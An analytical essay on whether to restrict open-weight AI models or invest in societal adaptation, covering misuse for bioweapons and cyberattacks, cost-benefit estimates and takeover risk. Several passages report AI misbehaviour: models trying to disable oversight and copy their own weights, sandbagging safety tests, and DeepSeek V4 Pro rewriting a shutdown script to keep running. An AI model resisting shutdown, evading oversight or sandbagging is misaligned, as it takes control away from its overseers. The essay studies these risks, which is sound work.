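Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. They compared advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which is useful in peacetime but can kill on a huge scale. To restrain powerful countries, they relied on deterrence, in which each country would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to use AI to dominate the others. For terrorists, they proposed nonproliferation, which limits what people are able to do, regardless of their intentions. They thought every country had an interest in nonproliferation, including rivals such as the United States and China.

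Their plan had three parts:

- **Chips.** Governments would keep track of high-end AI chips as they do of uranium, by monitoring shipments and stopping smugglers. Manufacturers could update the chips' built-in software so that each chip reports its location. Somebody would also have to check that owners who claimed to have scrapped old chips had really done so.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from hackers and from their own staff, including people who might leak them on principle.
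- **Safeguards.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would check who their customers were, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues listed open-weight models among the factors that make terrorism easier. Publishing weights gives terrorists the same file that a theft would, so the plan largely rules out openly releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon. They also doubted that defenders would keep up without such limits. Operators of power grids and similar systems often leave known software flaws unfixed for a long time, a problem called patch lag, so an attacker may not need to find a new flaw.

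### Where Toner parted company

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, broke the usual case for restriction into five steps:

1. AI is improving quickly, including at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to do such things that some of them will try.
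4. Society can't yet reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people.
5. The only way to manage this risk is therefore to prevent wide access to the models.

She thought the first four were basically right. This put her much closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than to critics such as 1a3orn, who had disputed whether a lack of information that a model could provide was what stopped people from making biological weapons. She also criticised supporters of open models who argued only that restrictions would be oppressive and ineffective, because the danger would remain even if they were right.

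Her objection to the fifth step was about cost. Building the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any particular model keeps getting cheaper. A government that wants to know who might build the most powerful system next year has a frontier target, and it can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A government that wants to stop novices from getting help with smallpox has a fixed-capability target, because a model good enough to provide that help stays good enough however far the leaders advance.

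If training a model with some dangerous ability first takes 100,000 chips, the same job would take about 13 chips five years later at the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, or about 100 at a fourfold rate. Inspectors can visit everyone who owns 100,000 chips, but too many people own 13 for inspectors to visit them all. Open weights make inspection harder still, because once somebody has published a suitable model, an attacker needs only enough chips to run it. Toner noted that a gaming laptop can be enough within a couple of years.

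She asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, governments could guard the mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would intrude on more people while catching fewer of the dangerous ones. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, which is one reason nonproliferation has been feasible.

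This argument is strong against permanent controls but weaker against temporary ones. Toner read Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. In their revised paper of 14 April, they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution", so they had accepted part of her point by then. The two sides still disagreed about emphasis, which would decide where a government put its money and its best people.

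### The adaptation buffer

Toner instead proposed treating the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Once a government can see what attackers will soon be able to do, it has a limited time to make attacks harder or less damaging. In 2024, NTIA had described a similar interval as a runway for making policy, with possible restrictions on weights in mind. Toner wanted to spend the time mostly on defences that would still work after the weights were public.

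The buffer can be longer than the lag between closed and open models, because it starts when people can clearly forecast an ability. For example, tests in January might show that the next generation of models will probably help novices make a known virus. If a closed model can do this in July and an open model in December, the lag is five months but the buffer is eleven. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and Toner supported limited efforts of this kind, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people.

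Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity included training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggested screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She noted that she isn't an expert in either field and offered these examples to show the scale of the work.

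Some people told Toner that the frontier was what mattered after all, since defenders could use the newest model against attackers with an older one. Zuckerberg had made a similar argument in 2024. Toner thought newer models would help defenders in some cases, as one part of preparing, but many useful defences don't involve AI.

The biological example also shows how hard forecasting is. Toner believed that the buffer for novices and known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had written, when describing its Deep Research system, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI was still using that phrase about GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear effect on whether novices finished the work. An early warning gives defenders more time, but officials may stop treating the danger as urgent if it always seems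 about to arrive.

### Fast progress, takeover and the "fig leaf"

Toner acknowledged that adaptation might not prevent a catastrophe. She didn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic turmoil and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems. Even one threat could be too much if infrastructure operators were very slow to change. She also worried that somebody might find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case delaying future releases would not help.

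Toner also excluded AI takeover from her argument. People have long experience of new tools that make criminals more powerful and have usually adapted to them, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, so she was much less confident that adapting would work. Some of the same controls make more sense against a takeover risk that comes from the most advanced systems, because they would then be aimed at the frontier. Export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many countries or companies can assemble hundreds of thousands. She thought self-reporting chips might also help the United States and China check that both were keeping an agreement.

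Toner then accused some of her allies of hiding their real concern behind misuse, which she called a "fig leaf". When she pressed people who argued for nonproliferation because of terrorists, many turned out to be at least as worried about takeover. They also expected progress to be so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly. Their actual aims were to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models, and give defenders time. Toner largely agreed with those aims, but she suspected that her allies talked about terrorists because takeover sounded "wacky".

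Her evidence is a set of private conversations, and she named nobody, so readers can't know how common this was. She exempted Hendrycks and colleagues, who seemed to mean what they said about misuse. Their paper also discusses loss of control openly, as a separate threat. But the practice she described would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about takeover. If the public case for a restriction rests on biological weapons, a study that finds little uplift weakens that case, even though it has no bearing on takeover. Opponents also end up debating surveillance of every chip owner in the world, when the people they are debating want an eighteen-month delay.

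### Intervening after a model has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had set out a general method for adaptation the year before Toner proposed it. The paper traces harm through five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most proposals for advanced AI, including all three parts of Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, act on the first two stages. Adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the other three.

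| Kind of adaptation | What it tries to do | Personalised phishing | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make dangerous use harder or costlier | Make staff contact details harder to find | Agree internationally to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Keep dangerous use from succeeding | Train staff to recognise fake messages | Use AI to find and fix flaws |
| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Keep misleading documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power |

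None of these measures depends on which model the attacker used or whether its weights were public. Bernardi and colleagues therefore saw adaptation as a way to keep more of the benefits of open release. They regarded adaptation and restriction as complements, and still wanted companies to release frontier models in stages to give society time to adjust.

They defined resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Adapting can be very slow. Britain eventually cut smoking and pedestrian deaths, but societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well understood.

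Bernardi and colleagues went further than Toner by applying the method to loss of control. In their example, institutions gradually hand more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until people can no longer supervise those decisions. Governments could limit automation in important roles, require human approval, and remove AI systems that decide badly. These are sensible responses to a gradual change that people can notice and reverse. They would do much less against a capable system that hid its aims or resisted removal, so the example doesn't really answer Toner's doubt.

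### Resilience and the habits of government

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had doubted predictions of a crime wave after the LLaMA leak, made a more political argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They considered an intervention more extraordinary the more it acted on harms that had not happened, burdened people who did not cause those harms, or bypassed normal lawmaking. They didn't rule out such measures but wanted a better justification for them, especially where investing in resilience could reduce the same risk.

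They expected nonproliferation to require ever wider restrictions. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and they put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would first have to restrict open weights, then perhaps access to closed models, then research. They also called the strategy brittle, because a society that relies on keeping models scarce will have no other defences if somebody finds a much cheaper way to train them.

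Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples are mixed evidence. Programs that find software flaws automatically have been "superhuman" for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to improve their software, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit there were bad periods when teenagers could knock major websites offline. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption, and encryption later made online banking possible. But encryption mainly protects people, and a flawed website can be repaired the next day, so we can't learn much from either case about a technology that could help someone start a pandemic.

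They acknowledged their proposal's main weakness, which is that resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and companies to cooperate for years, and the US government is bad at organising such cooperation. But a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. They therefore predicted that governments that neglected resilience would end up taking extraordinary measures.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that in June 2026 the White House set up voluntary reviews of new models and, less than two weeks later, banned access to Anthropic's Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Anthropic claimed that many openly available models had the weakness that prompted the ban. If so, the government had restricted a closed model while leaving similar risks in place.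 Leicht and Phillips-Robins feared a harsher reaction to a dangerous open model, because nobody can rely on safeguards that users can remove. They wanted CAISI to prepare tests for such models in advance so that officials would have options other than a ban.

### When the defence takes longer than the lag

Mythos was a fairly easy case for defenders. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used it privately to find and fix flaws, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a few weeks' head start might have been enough. They argued that biology is different because vaccines, stockpiles and better infrastructure take so long to prepare.

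Gene-synthesis screening shows how large the difference can be. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing it with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Some do this voluntarily, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included rules on screening. The White House published a framework the following April, and in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. In July 2026, almost 33 months after Biden's order, Leicht and Phillips-Robins still listed screening among the measures governments may need to set up.

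The timeline below assumes that work on both defences begins when a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, and that open models follow at the pace AISI estimated for hacking.

| Time since a closed model acquired the ability | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A few weeks | Makers of major software have fixed the flaws they found with private access |
| 4 to 7 months | An open-weight model has a similar ability |
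| Almost 33 months | Comprehensive gene-synthesis screening, at the American pace, is still unfinished |

To have screening ready before the open model arrived, the government would have had to start at least 26 to 29 months before the closed model gained the ability. Delaying the open release by another two years would almost close the gap. Much of the government's delay was political, though. Officials wrote the first framework in about six months, and a government that felt the threat was urgent could probably move much faster than the United States has.

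Software patching is also slower than the timeline suggests. A fix protects only those who install it, and in the Firefox experiment GLM-5.3 built its attacks from the published fixes. The time that matters may therefore be hours for careful users, but four to seven months may be much too short for the operators Hendrycks and colleagues described, who leave flaws unfixed for far longer.

Defenders in biology also have less room for error. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* cites a RAND analysis of five differences between attack and defence, four of which favour attackers. For instance, a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute every dose of a vaccine. A bank could tolerate defences that stop 95% of fraud attempts, but the same rate would be disastrous against engineered pandemics. If there were 20 independent serious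 attempts, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one would probably succeed.

Nonproliferation has the same problem, however. It fails if one developer publishes the weights, one employee leaks them or one spy sells them. An article on biosecurity in Lawfare concluded that the United States should build its strategy on resilience, not containment, because open models for designing proteins were already circulating. The long preparation times are therefore a reason to start on biological defences years early and to value any delay, but they don't make a permanent restriction more feasible.

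### Attacks with open models in late 2026

Evidence from real attacks began to accumulate in autumn 2026. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

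Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that guide an AI model through an attack, record what it learns and let it try again. Security testers originally built such programs to check their clients' defences. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

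Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attacker who named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the AI had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, a well-known kind of mistake that lets outsiders send commands to a website's database. The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said that even older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well in frameworks for doing this. Their safeguards were easy to overcome, and attackers whose requests failed could start a new session.

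This is close to the sudden improvement in existing models that Toner had feared. The rise began 20 months after DeepSeek released R1. Attackers did not need models that matched the frontier, because better software around the models made up much of the difference. The lag between one model's release and another's does not account for these software gains. Restricting new open models in 2026 would have come too late to stop attacks with older ones.

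In other ways the attacks supported Toner's approach. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks also left many traces for defenders to detect, although later frameworks may be stealthier. A hospital that had fixed its old flaws would have been fairly safe whichever model the attackers chose.

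But the victims had not fixed the weaknesses, and some suffered outages or lost control of their systems. They had known about this kind of weakness for years, far longer than any adaptation buffer, so more time alone would probably not have saved them. Adapting quickly can also cause problems. Johnson reports that American policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed partly due to the rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials who wrote about the attacks, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough. An AI agent's mistakes do less harm to an attacker using it on somebody else's network than to a hospital using it on its own.

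It is hard to tell how much the open weights added, because the NCSC mentioned open models and illegally resold access to closed ones together, and press accounts of its findings don't give the number of attacks that used each. If criminals can easily buy stolen access to a closed model, publishing weights may not make much difference to them. The NCSC's records also won't include attackers whom nobody detected. Hacking is an easier test of adaptation than engineered viruses, since a company can usually restore its systems after a break-in. The autumn's attacks provide no evidence about whether a country could adapt to such viruses in time.

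On 1 December the NCSC warned of a "significant step up" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* had predicted in November that AI-powered attacks would hit critical infrastructure within two years. If the two models are closed and open-weight models follow at AISI's estimated lag, attackers will be able to download a comparable model between April and July 2027.

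## Whether people who fear AI takeover should oppose open release

Somebody who expects AI systems themselves to seize power may see cyberattacks like those in autumn 2026 as a lesser problem, because people chose the targets. But people who share that fear disagree about open weights. Some think misuse will come first and deserves more attention now. Others think open weights reduce the risk of takeover enough to outweigh a very large number of deaths. Still others think open weights spread the risk to places where nobody is trying to control it.

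### Why misuse might come first

A model that can explain the necessary biology well could help someone make a virus, and such a model could exist years before any system that could take over. The person supplies the harmful goal, so this could happen even if nothing went wrong in the model's training.

Better alignment doesn't solve this problem, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a murderer too. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) takes this idea to its extreme by imagining that developers have learned to align AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can). Herd expected them to make it follow its owners' orders rather than pursue the good of humanity, because people who run AI projects tend to like power and prefer their own values. An obedient system is probably also easier to build,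 because its owners can correct it as they go.

The first owners of an AGI could try to stop anybody else from building one, a step that safety researchers call a pivotal act. Herd doubted they would succeed. Unless progress was very fast, their system would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or start a nuclear war. The owners might also be too afraid to try. If they didn't stop others, more and more people would get AGIs that could improve themselves, until somebody told theirs to hide, build automated factories, make itself more intelligent and take over. Since the first to attack would probably win, everybody else would have a reason to attack sooner.

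Herd took some comfort from nuclear deterrence, which has held so far, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the risk of an attack grows with the number of owners. If each owner independently had a 0.1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 0.9% with nine owners and 63% with 1,000.

One reader pointed out that if the first attacker wins, the first owner of an AGI could also have carried out a successful pivotal act, so it is odd to assume that attacks are easy and pivotal acts are hard. Somebody replied that an attack might succeed but do such terrible harm that responsible owners would keep putting it off and leave it to the worst ones. That is possible, but it makes the scenario narrower. Another reader thought that only biology favoured attackers so strongly. After the discussion, Herd thought that people could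 live for a while with a handful of AGIs under a few governments. He hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman system would see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium.

Publishing the weights of an AGI that can improve itself would make it available to far more than a handful of people. One of Herd's readers added that alignment in current open models isn't "sticky", since anybody can retrain a model with good values to simply obey. People who fear takeover therefore have a strong reason to oppose such a release. The argument applies much less to a model like R1, which couldn't have hidden, built factories or made itself smarter.

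### The stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. Its safety policy requires these protections once a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could do this, though it had not concluded that it could. Its policy allowed it to take precautions while it kept testing. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the protections earlier because its next models were increasingly likely to need them.

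Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the company's safeguards against misuse and theft of its models. Programs called classifiers scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about weapons. Other systems look for jailbreaks that got through, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find new ones. More than 100 security controls guard the weights against theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the file is so large, copying it out would take a thief a long time, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice. The measures are mainly meant to stop criminals and terrorists, and they aren't meant to block single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

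A developer that publishes its weights gives up all of these protections. Other companies seemed likely to reach the same level of ability soon, if they hadn't already, and some of them published their weights.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, considered what would happen if such a model had open weights. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he estimated that open models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability.

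Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt thought the models would raise the chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. A rise of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths (0.001 × 30 million). To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people with the rise still at 0.1. His wording allows for a combination of the two, and he expected a few extremely deadly outcomes to account for much of the average.

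One reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another doubted that the danger was so large, since terrorists could already do far more damage by simple means than they attempt. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk a lot. But even a few half-competent attempts would justify probabilities this low, and one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States.

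He believed that experts would give similar figures. When Vasco Grilo asked about this under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, Greenblatt said that more formal models based on expert surveys existed but had not yet come out. Grilo compared the estimate with deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or 2.36 million people a year at today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths would raise that by about 4%. The comparison makes the estimate sound less outlandish but is not evidence for it, because most of the average probably comes from a few natural disasters, above all the influenza of 1918, which have no bearing on how many terrorists would use a chatbot.

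The estimate also applies only to models that help amateurs this much. Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 already did, if used as effectively as possible. The later laboratory trial with novices had too few successes to settle the question. If closed models have the ability but lack good safeguards, open weights add fewer deaths than he calculated, because a terrorist could use a closed model instead.

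Greenblatt put the cost at $1 million to $10 million per death, including the wider economic damage of pandemics, or $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open release would have to raise the world's economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a closed service would. He doubted that it would, and he would consider such releases harmful if nothing else were at stake.

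### How small a benefit would be enough

But Greenblatt thought much more was at stake. He put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other dangers from advanced AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights might reduce this risk by helping safety researchers outside AI companies, who could retrain a model however they liked, use a version that never refuses requests and study how it works internally. More people would also see for themselves what AI can do, which might make governments take it more seriously.

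Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open release causes 100,000 expected deaths, that is one part in 16,000 of the total, so the year would break even if it lowered humanity's expected losses from 20% to 19.99875%. For somebody who expects AI to kill only 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, a year of release would have to cut that toll by 1.25%, which would be a lot to expect from one group of published models. Two people could agree on every fact about biological weapons and still reach opposite conclusions about open weights, because one of them expects 200 times as many deaths from AI.

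The sums don't account for the fact that nobody can recall published weights, so the deaths would continue every year unless biological defences improved. Over five years, 500,000 people would die, and the break-even point would rise to one part in 3,200. The sums also leave out Greenblatt's concern about humanity losing its influence over the future, and including it would lower the break-even point.

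The tiny fraction is misleading in a more important way, because it works just as well in reverse. If open weights make takeover slightly more likely, they add deaths on the same enormous scale. Suppose somebody knows how large the effect on AI's expected death toll will be but not its direction. If *p* is the chance that release lowers the toll, and *E* is the number of deaths it would prevent or add, release breaks even when:

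(2*p* − 1) × *E* = 100,000

With 1.6 billion expected deaths from AI, the results are:

| Size of the effect on AI's death toll | Deaths prevented or added (*E*) | Confidence needed that release helps (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 1.6 million | 53% |
| 1% | 16 million | 50.3% |

Once the effect reaches 0.1%, making it ten times as large hardly changes how confident a person needs to be to favour release. But someone whose confidence drops from 55% to 45% should switch to opposing it. For people who share Greenblatt's fears, the 100,000 deaths matter much less than whether open weights make takeover more or less likely.

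Nobody has measured the net effect of open release on the risk of AI takeover. Greenblatt wrote that his view depended on "tricky quantitative questions" and that he wouldn't justify it fully. He said open weights help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thought was probably bad, but might also slow progress by cutting the leading companies' revenue. One of Yudkowsky's readers had suggested the latter effect after Alpaca.

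### What Greenblatt would campaign for

Greenblatt called open release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and said that nobody should read his post as an endorsement of companies publishing these models. He wrote that a company that did so would be acting aggressively and on its own authority, unless a neutral and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

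His advice was about how people who mainly fear takeover should spend their political effort, such as lobbying, writing op-eds and organising employees. He did not object to people simply saying that a release would be unacceptably dangerous.

| What they should not campaign for | What they should campaign for |
|---|---|
| New company rules against publishing models that substantially help amateurs make these weapons | Companies keeping any such rules they already have |
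| Rules that take effect at a lower level of ability | Better tests and better reasons for the thresholds |
| Condemning a release as very harmful on balance because it helps amateurs | Criticising companies that weaken their rules without a serious explanation or mislead people about the danger |

Greenblatt reasoned that if people who fear takeover opposed open release, they would be fighting a popular movement over something that probably helps them. Two months earlier, Toner had complained that people cited misuse to hide their fear of takeover. Greenblatt's objection to that tactic is stronger, since he thought the tactic might not even lead to the right policy.

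The advice, though, gives companies a reason not to promise to withhold dangerous models, since a company can expect protests if it breaks such a promise but escapes that criticism if it never made one. Greenblatt did want some pressure on both kinds of company, and said it would be unacceptable for any company to publish without seriously testing for this danger and trying to reduce it. He thought better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this stage, and that filtering virology out of the training data might cut it by half or two-thirds.

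He would change his mind about open release if models reached any of several points:

- They could speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.
- They could copy themselves to other computers, find resources and adapt without human help.
- They could significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. He was less sure about this one.

He also opposed releases that would reveal important new training methods to rivals. But he might favour publishing even very capable models if researchers had basically solved misalignment, depending on how dangerous biological weapons were by then. If he expected governments and companies to handle future risks reasonably well, he would no longer think the 100,000 deaths were worth it.

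Greenblatt wasn't sure that campaigning would be useful even against the more capable models, because he guessed that large companies and governments wouldn't want to release them anyway. He also rejected the idea of opposing earlier models to set a precedent, because it would mean a big fight over something campaigners only partly believed in. Much of his advice therefore depends on companies and governments choosing to stop open releases in time.

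### Does the research benefit require the largest models?

In one of the best replies, a reader had looked for safety research that used the weights of V3 or R1 and found hardly any. Researchers mostly used smaller models, such as an 8-billion-weight model distilled from R1, or Alibaba's 32-billion-weight QwQ. If that continued, developers could publish good small models and keep the largest ones closed, and safety research would lose little. Small models will also take longer to become useful to terrorists. Their developers would lose less business by removing biology from the training data, because customers who want a model for biology would choose a large one anyway.

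One commenter in the same discussion accepted that future open models might not matter much for safety, but noted that people did use Llama models with 70 billion weights, which could come fairly close to the frontier. The commenter predicted that people would move to somewhat larger models.

A company could also help researchers without publishing weights, by showing outsiders a model's full reasoning or letting them retrain it on the company's own machines. This objection is strong because such access would provide most of the benefit of open release while avoiding much of the harm. Greenblatt accepted that better access of this kind would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". People who fear takeover might therefore achieve more by campaigning for access than by taking either side on open release.

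### More hands and worse decisions

Another reader, worried about governments as well as amateurs, argued that North Korea probably can't build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to retrain a published one. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument, although it generally favours openness and credits open models with much of the progress in understanding the inner workings of AI. It warns that people can easily be too scared of terrorists, and that a more central danger is a country like North Korea becoming able to kill billions. Defenders can improve software and infrastructure, but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

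If so, counting only amateur bioterrorists understates the harm open release could do. But a hostile government could also steal weights, as Zuckerberg had argued, so this danger wouldn't disappear if companies stopped publishing them.

The same reader questioned whether deaths from pandemics and deaths from takeover can be added up separately. Covid-19 seemed to make society "dumber and more reactive", and an outbreak during a critical period for AI might do the same. Suppose a pandemic made people worse at managing AI, and this raised AI's expected death toll by a tenth, or 160 million. At a 0.33% yearly chance of a pandemic, this would add about 530,000 expected deaths, five times the expected direct toll. The benefit needed to break even would rise from one part in 16,000 to about one in 2,500.

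The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, and an AI-assisted attack might instead frighten governments into regulating AI properly. But Greenblatt counts greater public awareness as a benefit of open weights, so he should also count the ways a disaster could make the public's decisions worse.

Another reader described how open release could lead to extinction without any terrorist being involved. A misaligned model could deliberately do badly on its developer's safety tests, the developer would publish it, and copies would then spread by themselves. The reader thought some people should call open release a terrible idea in advance, so that others would listen to them after something went wrong.

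### Loss of control outside the laboratories

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) focused on this danger a few months before Greenblatt's post. Its author generally supports open source and didn't want to regulate open models at the time, but worried that most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control. A laboratory can monitor its model, limit its access and shut it down, but somebody running a downloaded copy may do none of this.

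Some people will deliberately tell an AI to do harm. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up ChaosGPT, a program that used AI to plan and act by itself, and told it to destroy humanity and achieve global dominance. It did no serious harm, but a similar program using a much better model might.

Someone who fine-tunes an open model could make it misaligned by accident. In the 2025 study *Emergent Misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. On subjects unrelated to programming, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Few people who fine-tune a downloaded model will check for side effects like these.

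In August 2024 the post's author had asked several researchers at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, why they worried so much less about open models than about laboratories. The usual answer was that closed models would stay ahead. A laboratory would therefore see the danger first, and the rest of the world would have time to keep it out of open models. *We Have No Plan* calls this the view that loss of control is "mainly a labs problem", and gives four reasons why the early warning might not help:

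1. **The laboratory might keep quiet.** Anthropic had probably made the strongest promises about disclosure, but it promised only summaries of tests on models it had deployed, not on those still in development.
2. **Experts might not agree that the warning was serious.** In experiments in 2024, models including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to disable their oversight and to copy what they believed were their own weights. Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered, and senior policymakers showed almost no concern.
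3. **Other developers might keep publishing.** Zuckerberg had argued that open models were safer against unintended harm. One capable open model is enough to spread the danger, however many other companies hold back.
4. **Governments might not stop them.** Even SB 1047, a fairly modest bill in one state, had met fierce opposition.

A ban would also be very hard to enforce. It would have to cover every country, because developers could move and an uncontrolled system could do damage anywhere. Governments would have to agree on it before open models caught up with closed ones, a lag that Epoch AI then put at about a year. Somebody might leak the weights of closed models anyway. Decades of laws against pirated films haven't kept people from getting them, so an effective ban might need severe penalties and extreme surveillance. The author considered these unrealistic unless a catastrophe had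 already happened.

The argument is persuasive that little would prevent a problem detected in a laboratory from also appearing in an open model, but less persuasive about how bad the result would be. A researcher who studies control methods replied that the world is still better off if the most powerful developers keep their own systems under control, even while others run misaligned ones. The controlled systems could defend people against the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources. This resembles Zuckerberg's argument that large actors can check small ones, and both arguments are weak where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology.

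Another reader pointed out that publishing weights doesn't give anyone the chips to run them. Generating instructions for a weapon takes very little computing, so open weights help a terrorist a lot. A system that tried to take over would probably need many copies of itself working at once, and someone with a few rented servers couldn't run them. An open model on a few servers may therefore pose less risk of takeover than the same model in a large data centre. The difference shrinks as models get cheaper to run, or if the system is good enough at hacking to use other people's computers.

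### DeepSeek's model and the off switch

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the best public test of these fears on an open model. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, a fee agreed in advance to examine the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, and DeepSeek couldn't review, change or block the findings.

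Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes a test in which Concordia AI gave the model a task in a simulated workplace containing a script that would switch the model off when the task was done. Without extra safeguards, V4 Pro rewrote the script to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases. In one case, it made the script only print "shutdown suppressed" and then kept working. With the safeguards on, the rate was 12%.

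People who download the weights don't get the safeguards that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, so the 40% figure is closer to their situation. But it doesn't measure how often V4 Pro would resist in ordinary use. In 80% of the runs without safeguards, the model showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, and those runs could include every one in which it resisted. It might have treated the script as a puzzle to solve. Or it might behave worse when it doesn't detect a test, in which case the result would understate the problem. Concordia AI itself urged care in interpreting the result and, according to Faisal, warned against treating the behaviour as evidence of intent.

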